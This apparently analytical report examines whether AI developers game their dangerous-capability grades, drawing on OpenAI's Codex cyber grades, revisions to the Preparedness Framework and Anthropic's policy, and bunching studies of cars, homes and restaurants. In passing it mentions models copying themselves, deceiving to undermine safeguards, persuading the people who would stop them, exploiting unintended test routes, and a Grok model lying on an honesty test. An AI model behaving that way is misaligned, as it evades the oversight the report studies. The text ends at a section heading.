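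Using the highest of five scores causes the opposite error, since a model one standard deviation below the line would get the stricter grade 58% of the time. Averaging avoids both biases if the errors are random. But weak elicitation can only lower a score, which is a reason to give higher results more weight. Leaked answers and unintended shortcuts, on the other hand, can raise a score. The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. If all five share a bad prompt, they share its error, and the developer gains less by picking the lowest score.

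Requiring a model to pass several tests before it gets the stricter grade is similar to grading it on its lowest score. If there are three independent tests and the model is one standard deviation above the threshold on each, it will miss at least one, and so avoid the stricter grade, 40% of the time. OpenAI uses a rule of this kind for its cyber grades.

### Cars, houses and restaurants

The best evidence that people aim for the favourable side of a category boundary comes from older rating systems with thousands of cases. In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) studied the US Gas Guzzler Tax, which rises in steps as a car's official fuel economy falls. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon owes $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 owes $5,400. Between 1991 and 2009, 150 taxed models had ratings ending in .5, just on the favourable side of a step, and 99 had ratings ending in .4. If the two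 endings were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided in favour of .5 would occur about 7 times in 10,000.

The comparison groups strengthen the case. Cars efficient enough to escape the tax showed no such bunching, and neither did light trucks in the taxed range, which were exempt. Among taxed cars, models with higher sales were more likely to be on the favourable side, as expected if adjusting a model has a fixed cost. The main exceptions were very expensive cars with low sales, whose buyers may not care about a few hundred dollars.

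Carmakers could not gain much by repeating the test, because US rules required them to report every valid result and average them. Sallee and Slemrod think carmakers mostly made small late changes to the cars, such as lighter parts, slicker lubricants or a spoiler. Those changes save a little fuel, so the better rating is partly deserved. Other changes may save less fuel on the road than in the test. Some manual cars force the driver to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds, reputedly to reduce the tax, and companies sell kits that they say disable the feature. Bunching therefore shows that somebody aimed for the boundary, but not whether the measurement is false.

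Researchers disagree about this point in Ireland, where energy certificates place homes on a 15-grade scale. Collins and Curtis (2018), in *Bunching of residential building energy performance certificates at threshold values*, examined homes that had received grants for energy renovations and had been rated for their condition before and after the work. The "after" ratings bunched on the favourable side of most grade limits, but the "before" ratings did not. The excess came to about 4.5% of assessments, or 5,106 homes, and was proportionally largest where the letter of the grade changed.

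Irish assessors can see the grade change as they enter data, so they could falsify an entry or advise the owner to fit a few efficient light bulbs. Homes just inside a better grade had more low-energy lighting on record. No assessor with at least 300 assessments stood out. Collins and Curtis concluded that owners were probably aiming for the better grade by honest means, but they could not confirm this without inspecting the homes. Hyland, Alberini and Lyons (2016), in *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Labeling*, had interpreted the bunching of Irish homes just inside better grades as a sign that assessors are more lenient near the boundaries.

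The French evidence points more clearly to manipulation. *Pursuing the green nudge premium* (Civel, Creti and colleagues, 2023) found obvious bunching in a database of 3.5 million certificates, but the recorded features of the homes did not jump at the class limits. If owners had made real improvements to reach a better class, some of those features should have jumped too, unless the database left out the ones that mattered. French sellers choose and pay their certifier, and *Certification, Manipulation and Competition* (Civel, Creti and colleagues, 2025) found that manipulation was more likely where certifiers faced more competition. Collins and Curtis had found little sign of such a link in Ireland.

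Graders can favour firms near a category boundary even when the firms do not pay them. In Los Angeles County, health inspectors deduct points from 100 and restaurants display only a letter, with an A starting at 90. Scores had long bunched at 90, so in 2017 the county added a 3-point penalty for inspections with more than one 4-point violation. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment*, compared similar inspections in which the new rule could or could not change the letter grade. Where it could, inspectors became 46% more likely, in relative terms, to record the lesser deduction for a violation. The inspectors who responded most strongly to the letter grade appeared to be generally stricter than their colleagues.

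Teachers behaved similarly when they marked New York's high school exit exams. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers inflated about 40% of scores near the pass marks. Even a conscientious grader can evidently find it hard to let someone fail by a point or two. Staff at an AI company who have worked on a model for months have at least as much reason to feel that way, and their employer has money at stake.

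### Why counting AI models will not work

These studies needed a lot of data, and only a few dozen frontier models have been graded. If researchers had 40 models and a fifth of them lay close to a line, about the same share as in the car data, they would have eight to test. At least seven of the eight would have to be on the favourable side to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. That would happen 3.5% of the time with no gaming, and only 11% of the time if developers tilted the odds as much as carmakers did, to roughly 60:40. Even if developers tilted the odds to 80:20, researchers would miss the gaming about half the time.

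Researchers would need about 150 models close to a category boundary to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60:40 split towards the favourable side. Since only about one in five models is that close, they would need about 750 models in total.

Real AI data would be harder to use than this. Developers seldom publish a model's score and the threshold on the same scale, and they often change the tests between releases. Each company's models also improve over time, so their scores cross a given threshold about once, with perhaps one or two models near it. Researchers would also have no equivalent of the exempt trucks. OpenAI's old threshold between low and medium, which had no consequences, might have served as a comparison if OpenAI had kept it. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the absence of visible bunching among AI grades. The alternative is to examine one change of grade closely.

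### OpenAI's cyber grades up to GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. In the months before, it defined a High model as one that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. OpenAI looked at past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills. It matched a test to each skill: capture-the-flag for finding and exploiting flaws, Cyber Range for complete operations, and CVE-Bench for consistency.

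| Model | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Cyber Range: 11 older scenarios | Cyber Range: 4 scenarios added in February | Cyber grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (18 November 2025) | 76% | Slightly lower than GPT-5.2-Codex | 9 passed | 0 passed | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (18 December 2025) | Higher than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 87% | 8 passed | 0 passed | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February 2026) | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 10 passed | 2 passed | High, as a precaution |

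In November, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had missed its thresholds on capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench. It argued that even occasional mistakes, if they formed a consistent pattern, were incompatible with large-scale hacking. It also called strong results on all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High grade. The advisory group reviewed all the evidence and recommended against that grade, but asked for harder tests and faster investment in safeguards.

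On 10 December, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Eight days later it graded GPT-5.2-Codex below High. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) again gives consistency as the reason and attributes the decision to the advisory group and the company's leadership.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could no longer rule that out, so it treated the model as High. These decisions fit a single rule, under which a model that fails any necessary test is below High. A model that passes them all is graded High unless other evidence rules that out.

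The rule is open to two objections. First, a model can meet the definition of High by either of two routes, but the tests require all three skills together. A model that was brilliant at finding flaws but unreliable might meet the second route as worded and still fall below the High threshold. OpenAI answers that unreliable attackers make less progress and get caught, which is plausible, although an attacker with many targets can tolerate some failures. Second, OpenAI's wording varied. In its December announcement, a model that could "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions would count as High, whereas the system cards required it to automate them.

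The other objection is that the margin was very small and OpenAI did not state the threshold. If GPT-5.2-Codex missed the CVE-Bench threshold with 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex passed it with 90%, an unchanged threshold must lie between those scores. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, for a total of 102 attempts, so the two models were only about three successful attempts apart. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. A luckier run in December might have put GPT-5.2-Codex over this threshold, though the model may also have fallen short on Cyber Range.

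Results from outside testing varied by more than that for a single model. GPT-5.2-Codex's average success rate on Irregular's simulated network attacks was 79% in December and 68% in February, though in February Irregular ran the model with different software and may have used a different mix of challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 86% in February. GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older general-purpose model, scored 100% that month and matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in Irregular's other two categories. None of these tests shows the step up in ability that OpenAI's change of grade might suggest.

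Cyber Range does show a step up from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-5.3-Codex, but its size depends heavily on four scenarios that OpenAI added. GPT-5.2-Codex failed all four, which lowered its published pass rate from 73% in December to 53% in February. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the same 15 scenarios. On the 11 older ones alone, GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight.

Even a pass involves some judgement. In November, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a "partial" on a scenario called Leaked Token because the model had succeeded by exploiting an unintended misconfiguration. In December, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2-Codex a full pass for solving the same scenario by an unintended route, and listed the older model's result as a fail. Two similar results can therefore get different scores a month apart. This is poor evidence of gaming, though, because the scoring made the newer model look more capable.

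### Precaution at other thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the third step on its scale of protections, as a precaution. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model needed these protections.

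Anthropic later faced a similar problem with its threshold for AI research, which a model crosses if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. By February 2026, most of the automated tests were no longer useful for ruling this out because Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on them. In the model's system card, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to rule it out. None of them thought better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

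The staff may well have been right, and they knew the job better than any outsider, but 16 people is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, a unanimous answer would be consistent with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. The 16 also worked for the company whose obligations depended on the answer. The lack of a conclusive test led Anthropic to apply the stricter level to Claude Opus 4, but with Claude Opus 4.6 it led the company to rely on expert judgement, which favoured the milder level.

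A precautionary grade takes less work to repeat than to adopt the first time. OpenAI treated all three Codex models as High in biology, largely citing its treatment of earlier GPT-5 models, even though the Codex models scored below the median expert on a test of fixing laboratory protocols. It already had the safeguards from GPT-5, so applying them again took little extra work. Later precautionary grades in the same area are therefore weaker evidence of a developer's caution than the first.

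### Telling gaming from caution

In November and December, OpenAI gave the same main reason, consistency, for grading its models below High in cyber, and it stopped using that reason once a model passed. This is modest evidence against gaming, because a developer gaming its grade would probably find a new reason whenever a model overcame the old one. But OpenAI did not state the thresholds, so readers cannot tell whether the required level of consistency stayed the same.

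The February decision is better evidence, because OpenAI chose High when it had plenty of arguments for a lower grade. The capture-the-flag score had not improved, the outside results were mixed, and the model had solved nothing in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had also said repeatedly that passing its own three tests was not enough for High. It published all of this. It also disclosed the elicitation problem in November, although that weakened outside evidence for the lower grade.

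The timing is consistent with both gaming and caution. On 10 December OpenAI said it would soon introduce a programme giving vetted defenders access to stronger hacking capabilities, and it launched that programme with GPT-5.3-Codex. By February it therefore had a way to sell a model rated High, so the stricter rating was less of a burden than it would have been in November. A developer gaming the ratings would wait until it had such a programme, but a cautious developer that saw the threshold approaching would also prepare one in advance. Critics dispute whether the safeguards met OpenAI's own requirements. If they did not, the rating was even less of a burden. OpenAI's later designation of Astra is a stronger sign of caution because it interrupted the company's own work.

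OpenAI reran the two older models on the expanded Cyber Range, which partly checks the earlier grades. They passed 60% and 53% of the scenarios, far below GPT-5.3-Codex's 80%, so on that test the decision to separate them from the newer model looks reasonable. But OpenAI wrote the scenarios and selected the new ones, so the result would be more convincing if an outside team had chosen them.

Other evidence could better distinguish the two explanations. A dated note could show that OpenAI had set the CVE-Bench threshold before the December test. A log of every test run, including discarded ones, would show whether OpenAI had looked for faults as hard after reassuring scores as after alarming ones. An outside team could also rerun CVE-Bench on GPT-5.2-Codex many more times to find out whether the model had scored below the threshold only by chance.

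## Changing what a grade means between versions

Redefinition means changing the written meaning or scope of a grade from one version of a framework to the next. A developer writes its own capability thresholds and can publish a new version of them at any time. If it cannot get a model below a threshold, it can change the threshold without changing any test or score.

A developer can change what a grade means between versions in four ways. It can rewrite the threshold so that a model must do more (or less) to reach the grade. It can narrow the scope so that some danger or some kind of attacker no longer counts. It can delete a level. Or it can change the baseline, meaning the tools that testers compare the model's help against.

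A change of baseline is the hardest to notice. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and that each year's new model raises that figure by 5 percentage points. Testers who compare each model with what is already on the market will find a 5-point improvement every year, while testers who compare it with the tools of 2021 will find a 5-point improvement in the first year and a 15-point improvement in the third. If a grade requires a 15-point improvement, the first group will never assign it and the second will assign it in the third year, even though both use the same definition of the grade.

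### Honest revision and gaming

Developers can also have honest reasons for redefining grades. OpenAI called its first thresholds speculative, and it has probably learned things since then that justify changing them. Outsiders cannot see a developer's motives, but they can look at whether a change made a grade stricter or more lenient, when the developer made it, what reasons it gave and whether it re-graded its older models.

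A change to a risk grade's definition is stricter if more models reach the grade, and looser if fewer do. Looser changes deserve more suspicion because they save the developer trouble, but they can still be right, for instance if the old threshold included harmless models.

A developer benefits most from loosening a threshold when one of its models is close to it. This is also when the developer learns most about the threshold, because it has to apply the wording to a real case for the first time. Suspicious timing can therefore have an innocent explanation, but it is a reason to look harder at the other evidence.

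A published reason for changing what a grade means helps if it is specific enough for readers to check whether the developer applied it consistently, including where it made a grade stricter. A reason such as "We have learned a lot" is too vague to check because it could justify any change.

Re-grading is the most informative of the four. If a developer grades last year's model under the new text and the model drops a level, the change in text must have caused the drop, since the model is the same. Grading a new model under the old text works equally well. OpenAI did something similar when it reran two older Codex models on its expanded Cyber Range test, but it published no such comparison when it rewrote its framework.

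### OpenAI's two texts compared

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, sixteen months after the first and just before it released a new model, o3. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revisions, which included changes to the grades, as "targeted improvements" based on its own testing, outside advice and lessons from the field.

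| Grade or area | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Builds valuable exploits against hardened targets alone, or carries out such an attack from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
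| Biology, High: the task | Helps an expert develop a new threat, or helps someone with basic training create a threat | Helps someone with basic training create a known threat | Looser |
| Biology, High: the baseline | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | Stricter |
| Biology, Critical | Any of three routes, one of which is helping anyone at all create a known threat | The other two routes only | Looser |
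| AI research, High | Completes open-ended tasks on real company code that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Unclear |
| AI research, Critical | Does AI research with full autonomy, for example finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency | Is a superhuman research scientist, or yields a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Looser |
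| Survival and self-copying | Critical if a model can support and copy itself in the wild | On a research list, with no grade | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Graded together with biology and chemistry | On a research list, with no grade | Looser |
| Persuasion | Graded | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Dangers not yet identified | A standing category | Removed | Looser |
| Low and medium | Defined in every area | Removed | Unclear |

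Seven of the nine clear changes loosened the grading. If each change had been equally likely to loosen or tighten it, at least seven would have loosened it about 9% of the time, so the count alone proves little. The count is also a poor statistic because the changes were not independent, since three of the seven resulted from a single decision about which areas to grade. The changes also differ greatly in importance, and the most consequential one so far tightened the grading.

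### The line that caught Astra

The new wording of Critical in cybersecurity is easier for a model to meet, because a model that can exploit flaws in all software can also exploit them in many hardened systems, but not vice versa. The change also held back OpenAI itself. In August 2026, less than sixteen months later, OpenAI quoted the new wording when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical grade for Astra and was pausing some of its work.

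The evidence OpenAI published in September shows how much the edit mattered. When experts tested Astra on a hardened browser, the model combined unknown flaws into an attack that ran commands on the host computer once someone opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control. On a test built from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it also found and used two flaws nobody had reported.

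None of this would show that Astra could break into all software projects. Under the 2023 text, OpenAI would have had to use the other route to Critical, which is almost the same in both versions and requires a model to devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the company's first model at Critical. A developer that edited its thresholds purely for convenience would have kept the phrase "all software projects", because almost no model could meet that standard.

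The High threshold in cybersecurity is harder to compare. The 2025 text has softer targets but emphasises automation, whereas the 2023 text also covered a model that followed a detailed human strategy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, judged both cyber thresholds essentially unchanged and still worried that High was set too high. AI Lab Watch, a site that assesses AI companies' safety practices, warned in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that models might make human hackers far more effective before they automate anything, which a threshold built around automation could miss.

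### Biology gained a baseline and lost two clauses

The 2021 baseline made High stricter, as the example of the novices shows. OpenAI's 2023 text used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" and, for the low grade, compared models with existing resources such as textbooks and search engines. Existing resources now include other AI models. By fixing the comparison at 2021, before ChatGPT, OpenAI made sure that small improvements from one model to the next would add up.

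Removing the two clauses had the opposite effect. OpenAI removed the clause on novel threats from High and the clause on known threats from Critical. Its general principle could explain both removals, since High now covers existing routes to severe harm and Critical covers new ones. The principle is specific and OpenAI applied it in both directions, so the removals look more like tidying than gaming.

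But the revised definitions left gaps. A model that helps an expert develop a new but fairly weak pathogen no longer counts as High, because the threat is not known, and does not count as Critical, because the threat is not highly dangerous. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to catch this kind of model. It reasoned that a weak novel threat is an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which defences such as vaccines are much weaker or do not exist.

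The other gap is between High and Critical. A model that helps people with no training make a known weapon now gets the same grade as one that helps only people with a basic technical background. Under the 2023 text, the first model would have been Critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further until safeguards reduced the risk. Under the 2025 text it is High, which doesn't require OpenAI to stop training the model.

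Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had strengthened the biology thresholds and that the definitions made more sense. This is a fair judgement of the baseline, but it overlooks what the removed clauses covered. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that it is also unclear whether High means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that is the difference between 100 potential attackers and a million.

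OpenAI announced in June 2025, two months after the rewrite, that its models were approaching High in biology, which makes the timing somewhat suspicious. But OpenAI went on to treat its GPT-5 models as High in this area, so the looser wording did not keep them below that level. Outsiders cannot tell whether removing the clause from Critical kept any later model below Critical, because OpenAI has not published a grade for any later model under the old text.

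### A higher bar for automated research

OpenAI's 2023 definition of High for AI research required a model to complete a demanding piece of work by itself, while the 2025 definition was based on how much the model helped all of the company's researchers together. A model that completed one impressive task could meet the 2023 definition while adding little to the company's output, and another could meet the 2025 definition through thousands of small time savings.

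Mowshowitz objected to the new baseline. He argued that the models of April 2025 would already have been very close to High if measured against 2021, so OpenAI needed a reason to choose 2024. OpenAI gave none, although it had chosen 2021 for biology in the same table. A fixed baseline is still better than a moving one, and a model did eventually meet this threshold when OpenAI graded GPT-6.2 Astra High in November 2026.

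OpenAI clearly raised the threshold for Critical. Its 2023 example was a model that independently found and confirmed one way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 text requires either a superhuman research scientist or a fivefold acceleration in model development that lasts for several months. OpenAI calls the acceleration a lagging indicator. Mowshowitz calculated that at four weeks per generation, a developer that waits three months to confirm it will already have built three new generations of models, and probably more if each one speeds up work on the next.

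OpenAI said it separated self-improvement from the rest of autonomy because rapid acceleration in AI research is a distinct danger that needs different tests. It did not explain why Critical should require so much more than before. That counts against this change, even though OpenAI said at the time that it had no models at Critical and so gained nothing immediately.

### Areas that lost their grades

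In 2025 OpenAI adopted five conditions for grading an area of risk, which it credited partly to Meta's framework. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. After applying these conditions, OpenAI stopped grading persuasion, nuclear and radiological threats, and parts of autonomy.

OpenAI's reasons for the narrowing were strongest for nuclear weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to build one is classified, so a company cannot fully test how much a model helps outside a classified setting. Anyone trying to build one would also have to obtain fissile material. Mowshowitz disliked most of the narrowing but could accept this part.

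For long-range autonomy and self-copying, OpenAI wrote that its accounts of how the harm would happen were not mature enough. Mowshowitz replied that autonomy was advancing quickly and that a new benchmark, RepliBench, had shown that week how close models were to copying themselves. He would have kept a grade based on judgement until better tests existed. He had the better argument, because understanding a danger poorly makes its grade less certain but doesn't make the danger smaller. OpenAI said it might promote self-copying to a graded area, but set no date or trigger.

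The removal of persuasion was the most contested. OpenAI had graded several models, including GPT-4o and o1, medium for persuasion, one step below the grade that would have blocked release. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, that its usage rules and investigations already dealt with political manipulation, and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

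The last argument is hard to reconcile with the text it replaced. In 2023 OpenAI defined Critical persuasion as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and called it a weapon for controlling nation-states. Such a weapon could surely cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's argument is much more convincing for its 2025 models, whose likely harms were scams and propaganda, but a framework of this kind is supposed to help developers prepare for later models.

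Mowshowitz thought the only technical ground for excluding persuasion was the condition that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. He argued that persuasion might meet that condition in an unusual way, because the model could have persuaded the people who would have to stop the harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch, by contrast, accepted the removal because it was not very worried about models changing people's views, though it remained somewhat concerned about manipulation and deception.

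OpenAI's 2023 persuasion category covered political views, but it also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). OpenAI no longer grades either one. Parts of both reappeared on its research list, where it mentions deception as a way for a model to undermine its safeguards and social engineering as part of long-range autonomy.

OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, loss of control and a category that again covers nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI wrote this framework to meet legal requirements, and the EU's code of practice lists the same four risks. OpenAI's system cards still give no grade for manipulation. Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to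 its own framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Google DeepMind's addition weakens any claim that developers cannot usefully define a threshold for manipulation.

OpenAI also dropped its category for dangers it had not yet identified. Mowshowitz regretted this, arguing that a developer should assume in advance that such dangers exist, not just revise its framework once they become known. AI Lab Watch welcomed the change, saying that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. Looking for unexpected dangers may still be useful, but nobody can write a capability threshold for an unknown ability, so a grade in this category could never have meant much.

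### The case for Low and Medium

OpenAI removed the two lower grades because they had played no operational part in its work. But its stated purpose for them in 2023 was to monitor gradations of risk, which would help it get ahead of growing threats and tailor its response. A grade can serve that purpose without triggering any rule.

Medium also served as the limit for release, which OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention. No decision depended on the line between low and medium, but safeguards had to bring any model graded higher down to medium before release. The definition of medium therefore described the most that a released model should be able to do. OpenAI (2025) restated its limits on post-mitigation grades on 7 February 2025, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the AI summit in Paris. Ten weeks later, it had replaced the description of medium with a promise to "sufficiently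 minimize" risk.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz gave a fair account of the case against the lower grades. Any model OpenAI built would be at least low, everyone agreed that medium models could be sold, and every decent model would soon be medium. He still defended the full scale because it let observers place a model between two levels and ask how dangerous a medium model really was, and because it produced one clear chart.

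Deleting the medium grade also removed the only measure in the cybersecurity grades of how much a model speeds up human hackers. AI Lab Watch feared that the new High grade would miss this danger. A model that tripled the output of every professional attacker but automated nothing would clearly have been graded medium in 2023, but it might get no grade under the 2025 text.

This change rates in the middle on the four criteria. It did not exempt any model from a requirement, and OpenAI stated its reason openly, but it gave outsiders less warning of the next High model.

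### What the change log records

An appendix to OpenAI's second version lists twelve key changes, including the removal of the persuasion category, the new research list and the new kinds of report. The removal of the Low and Medium levels appears in the last sentence of an entry about how High and Critical relate to risk.

Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the log because it is incomplete, and comparing the two texts confirms this. The log omits the clauses that OpenAI cut from the biology grades, the new wording of Critical in cybersecurity and the end of the category for unidentified dangers. It also omits the removal of the rule that OpenAI would test again whenever effective computing power more than doubled. OpenAI called the entries "key changes", so it did not claim to list everything. But the omissions include a change that made the framework stricter and would have reflected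 well on the company, which suggests carelessness more than concealment.

The log also omits a weakened promise on audits. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent third parties would audit its scorecard tests. In 2025 it made outside evaluation depend on its own view of whether a release warranted it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the new wording was weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. Redefinitions like this are hard to judge. When a developer deletes a promise it never kept, its practice stays the same and its text becomes more accurate, but critics can no longer hold it to the promise.

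The first version of OpenAI's framework had a good procedure for such changes. A team proposing a change had to submit the new text with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The second version says only that the advisory group reviews proposals and makes a recommendation. In its announcement and change log, OpenAI gives reasons for the revisions but no evidence against them, so readers cannot tell what objections its staff raised.

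AI Lab Watch complains that the new text commits OpenAI to little. If that is right, OpenAI has little reason to change the text in future versions, because a developer gains little from rewriting a duty that is already loose enough to satisfy.

### If a rival releases first

OpenAI also added a clause letting it lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI did so, a model would keep the same grade but have to meet weaker requirements. The reasoning is that safeguards on one model achieve less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

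Under the conditions OpenAI set, it must rigorously confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Both outside commentaries included some praise for this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed doubt that OpenAI would stay more protective than a rival but argued that a public promise was better than none. It added that the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Mowshowitz liked the public acknowledgement and wanted more detail in it, including the rival's name and exactly what OpenAI would stop doing. He also feared that OpenAI could use the clause as an excuse when the rival's model was much weaker than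 its own.

He also pointed out that two companies could each claim the other was the reckless one. Suppose both have safeguards worth 10 points and each overrates its own by 2. The first company lowers its safeguards to 9, believes they are worth 11, and still considers itself the more protective. The second then lowers its safeguards to 8, which it believes are worth 10, and the first can respond by going down to 7. Each company believes it has kept its promise, but both have become less safe. If a trusted outsider compared the safeguards, as Mowshowitz proposed, the cuts would stop at the first step.

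The advisory group can also become more lenient without meeting these conditions, because it already considers the risk from other companies' models and the safeguards on them when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not require a formal adjustment or a public acknowledgement for this. In its September account of Astra, OpenAI defended the release by describing its own safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

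### Rewriting Critical with a Critical model in hand

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical in 2026 while the April 2025 version was still in force. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework, eleven days after saying it could not rule out a Critical grade for Astra.

OpenAI will therefore rewrite its framework under the conditions that most favour gaming, with released models already past the threshold. Its stated aims suggest stricter rules. The company said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and it had already tightened the isolation of its research systems and asked for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. At a briefing reported by Axios, it stressed that it was raising its standards generally as models improved,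 not simply reacting to the Hugging Face breach.

However, OpenAI also wants the new text to "better reflect the capabilities of future models", which could equally justify loosening the rules. OpenAI could add duties for models at Critical, or raise the threshold so that models like Astra are graded High again and the rule on halting development no longer applies to them. It might also add a level above Critical, which would separate models that now share a grade but could make Critical seem routine. Readers could easily tell these changes apart if OpenAI published Astra's grade under both the old text and the new one.

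### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's levels refer mainly to protections, so the company can make a level easier to reach by lowering the safeguards it requires, though not every change has done this. When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, a level described both a kind of model and the protection it needed. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to the protection and listed the capability thresholds separately, which made the policy clearer without obviously favouring any model.

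The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. The security standard for level 3 specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's files. It had covered the company's own employees, but the new version excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process those files. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3.

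This change loosened the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it. The exclusion covers the employees best placed to steal a model, and outsiders do not know how many of them there are. Re-grading would have been simple, because Anthropic only needed to state whether its security on 22 May would have satisfied the 13 May text.

Anthropic turned a shortfall into compliance by changing the standard. In its defence, it is extremely hard to stop a determined engineer who has legitimate access, and a company that admits this is more honest than one that claims full compliance. Anthropic also applied level 3 to Claude Opus 4 only as a precaution. But it could have been just as honest by leaving the standard alone, reporting that it fell short on insiders and giving a date for closing the gap.

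The third version of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, went much further by dropping Anthropic's unconditional commitment to pause training a more dangerous model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from stronger measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk and a roadmap for its safety work.

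The new version loosened Anthropic's duties but made disclosure stricter, and Anthropic was open about its reasons. It appeared less than three weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, when Anthropic had fallen back on a survey of 16 staff to rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for AI research. The timing is uncomfortable because Anthropic had a lot to gain from lighter duties, though it had also just learned that its old tests no longer worked.

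Anthropic's argument about competitors resembles OpenAI's clause on rivals but has fewer limits. OpenAI must point to a particular release, confirm it and announce that it is lowering its safeguards in response. Anthropic treated the industry's general behaviour as sufficient reason and changed its policy in advance, so no outsider can check whether the event that justified the change happened.

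## Keeping the grade but changing what it requires

A developer can openly assign the unfavourable grade and leave its framework's wording alone, but read the duties attached to that grade more narrowly than the wording suggests. Readers then have no old and new versions to compare, as they would if the developer had rewritten the framework. The scorecard also looks the same under either reading, so anyone who checks only the grades will miss the change.

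Developers have the most reason to change what a grade requires when a model is so capable that nobody would believe a lower grade. In the earlier example, moving a score below the line gained the developer 8 units, minus a loss that rose with the square of the distance. Suppose that, whatever the score, a narrow reading of the rules escapes duties worth 5 units and loses 2 units to criticism, for a net gain of 3. Shifting the score gains more than that only for models less than about 3.2 points above the line. The developer with a score of 80, who reported honestly because a ten-point shift would have lost more than it gained, would also gain 3 units from a narrow reading. An honest grade therefore doesn't guarantee that the developer will carry out the duties that go with it.

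Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But when test results no longer permit such a declaration, a developer under the same pressure would have to change the rules to relieve it.

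Gallagher's article presents the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks developers' safety policies. In one example, xAI said in August 2025 that it would not deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. That exception was easy to spot because the limit was a number. OpenAI describes its duties in words, which makes disputes about them harder to settle.

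### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards against misalignment

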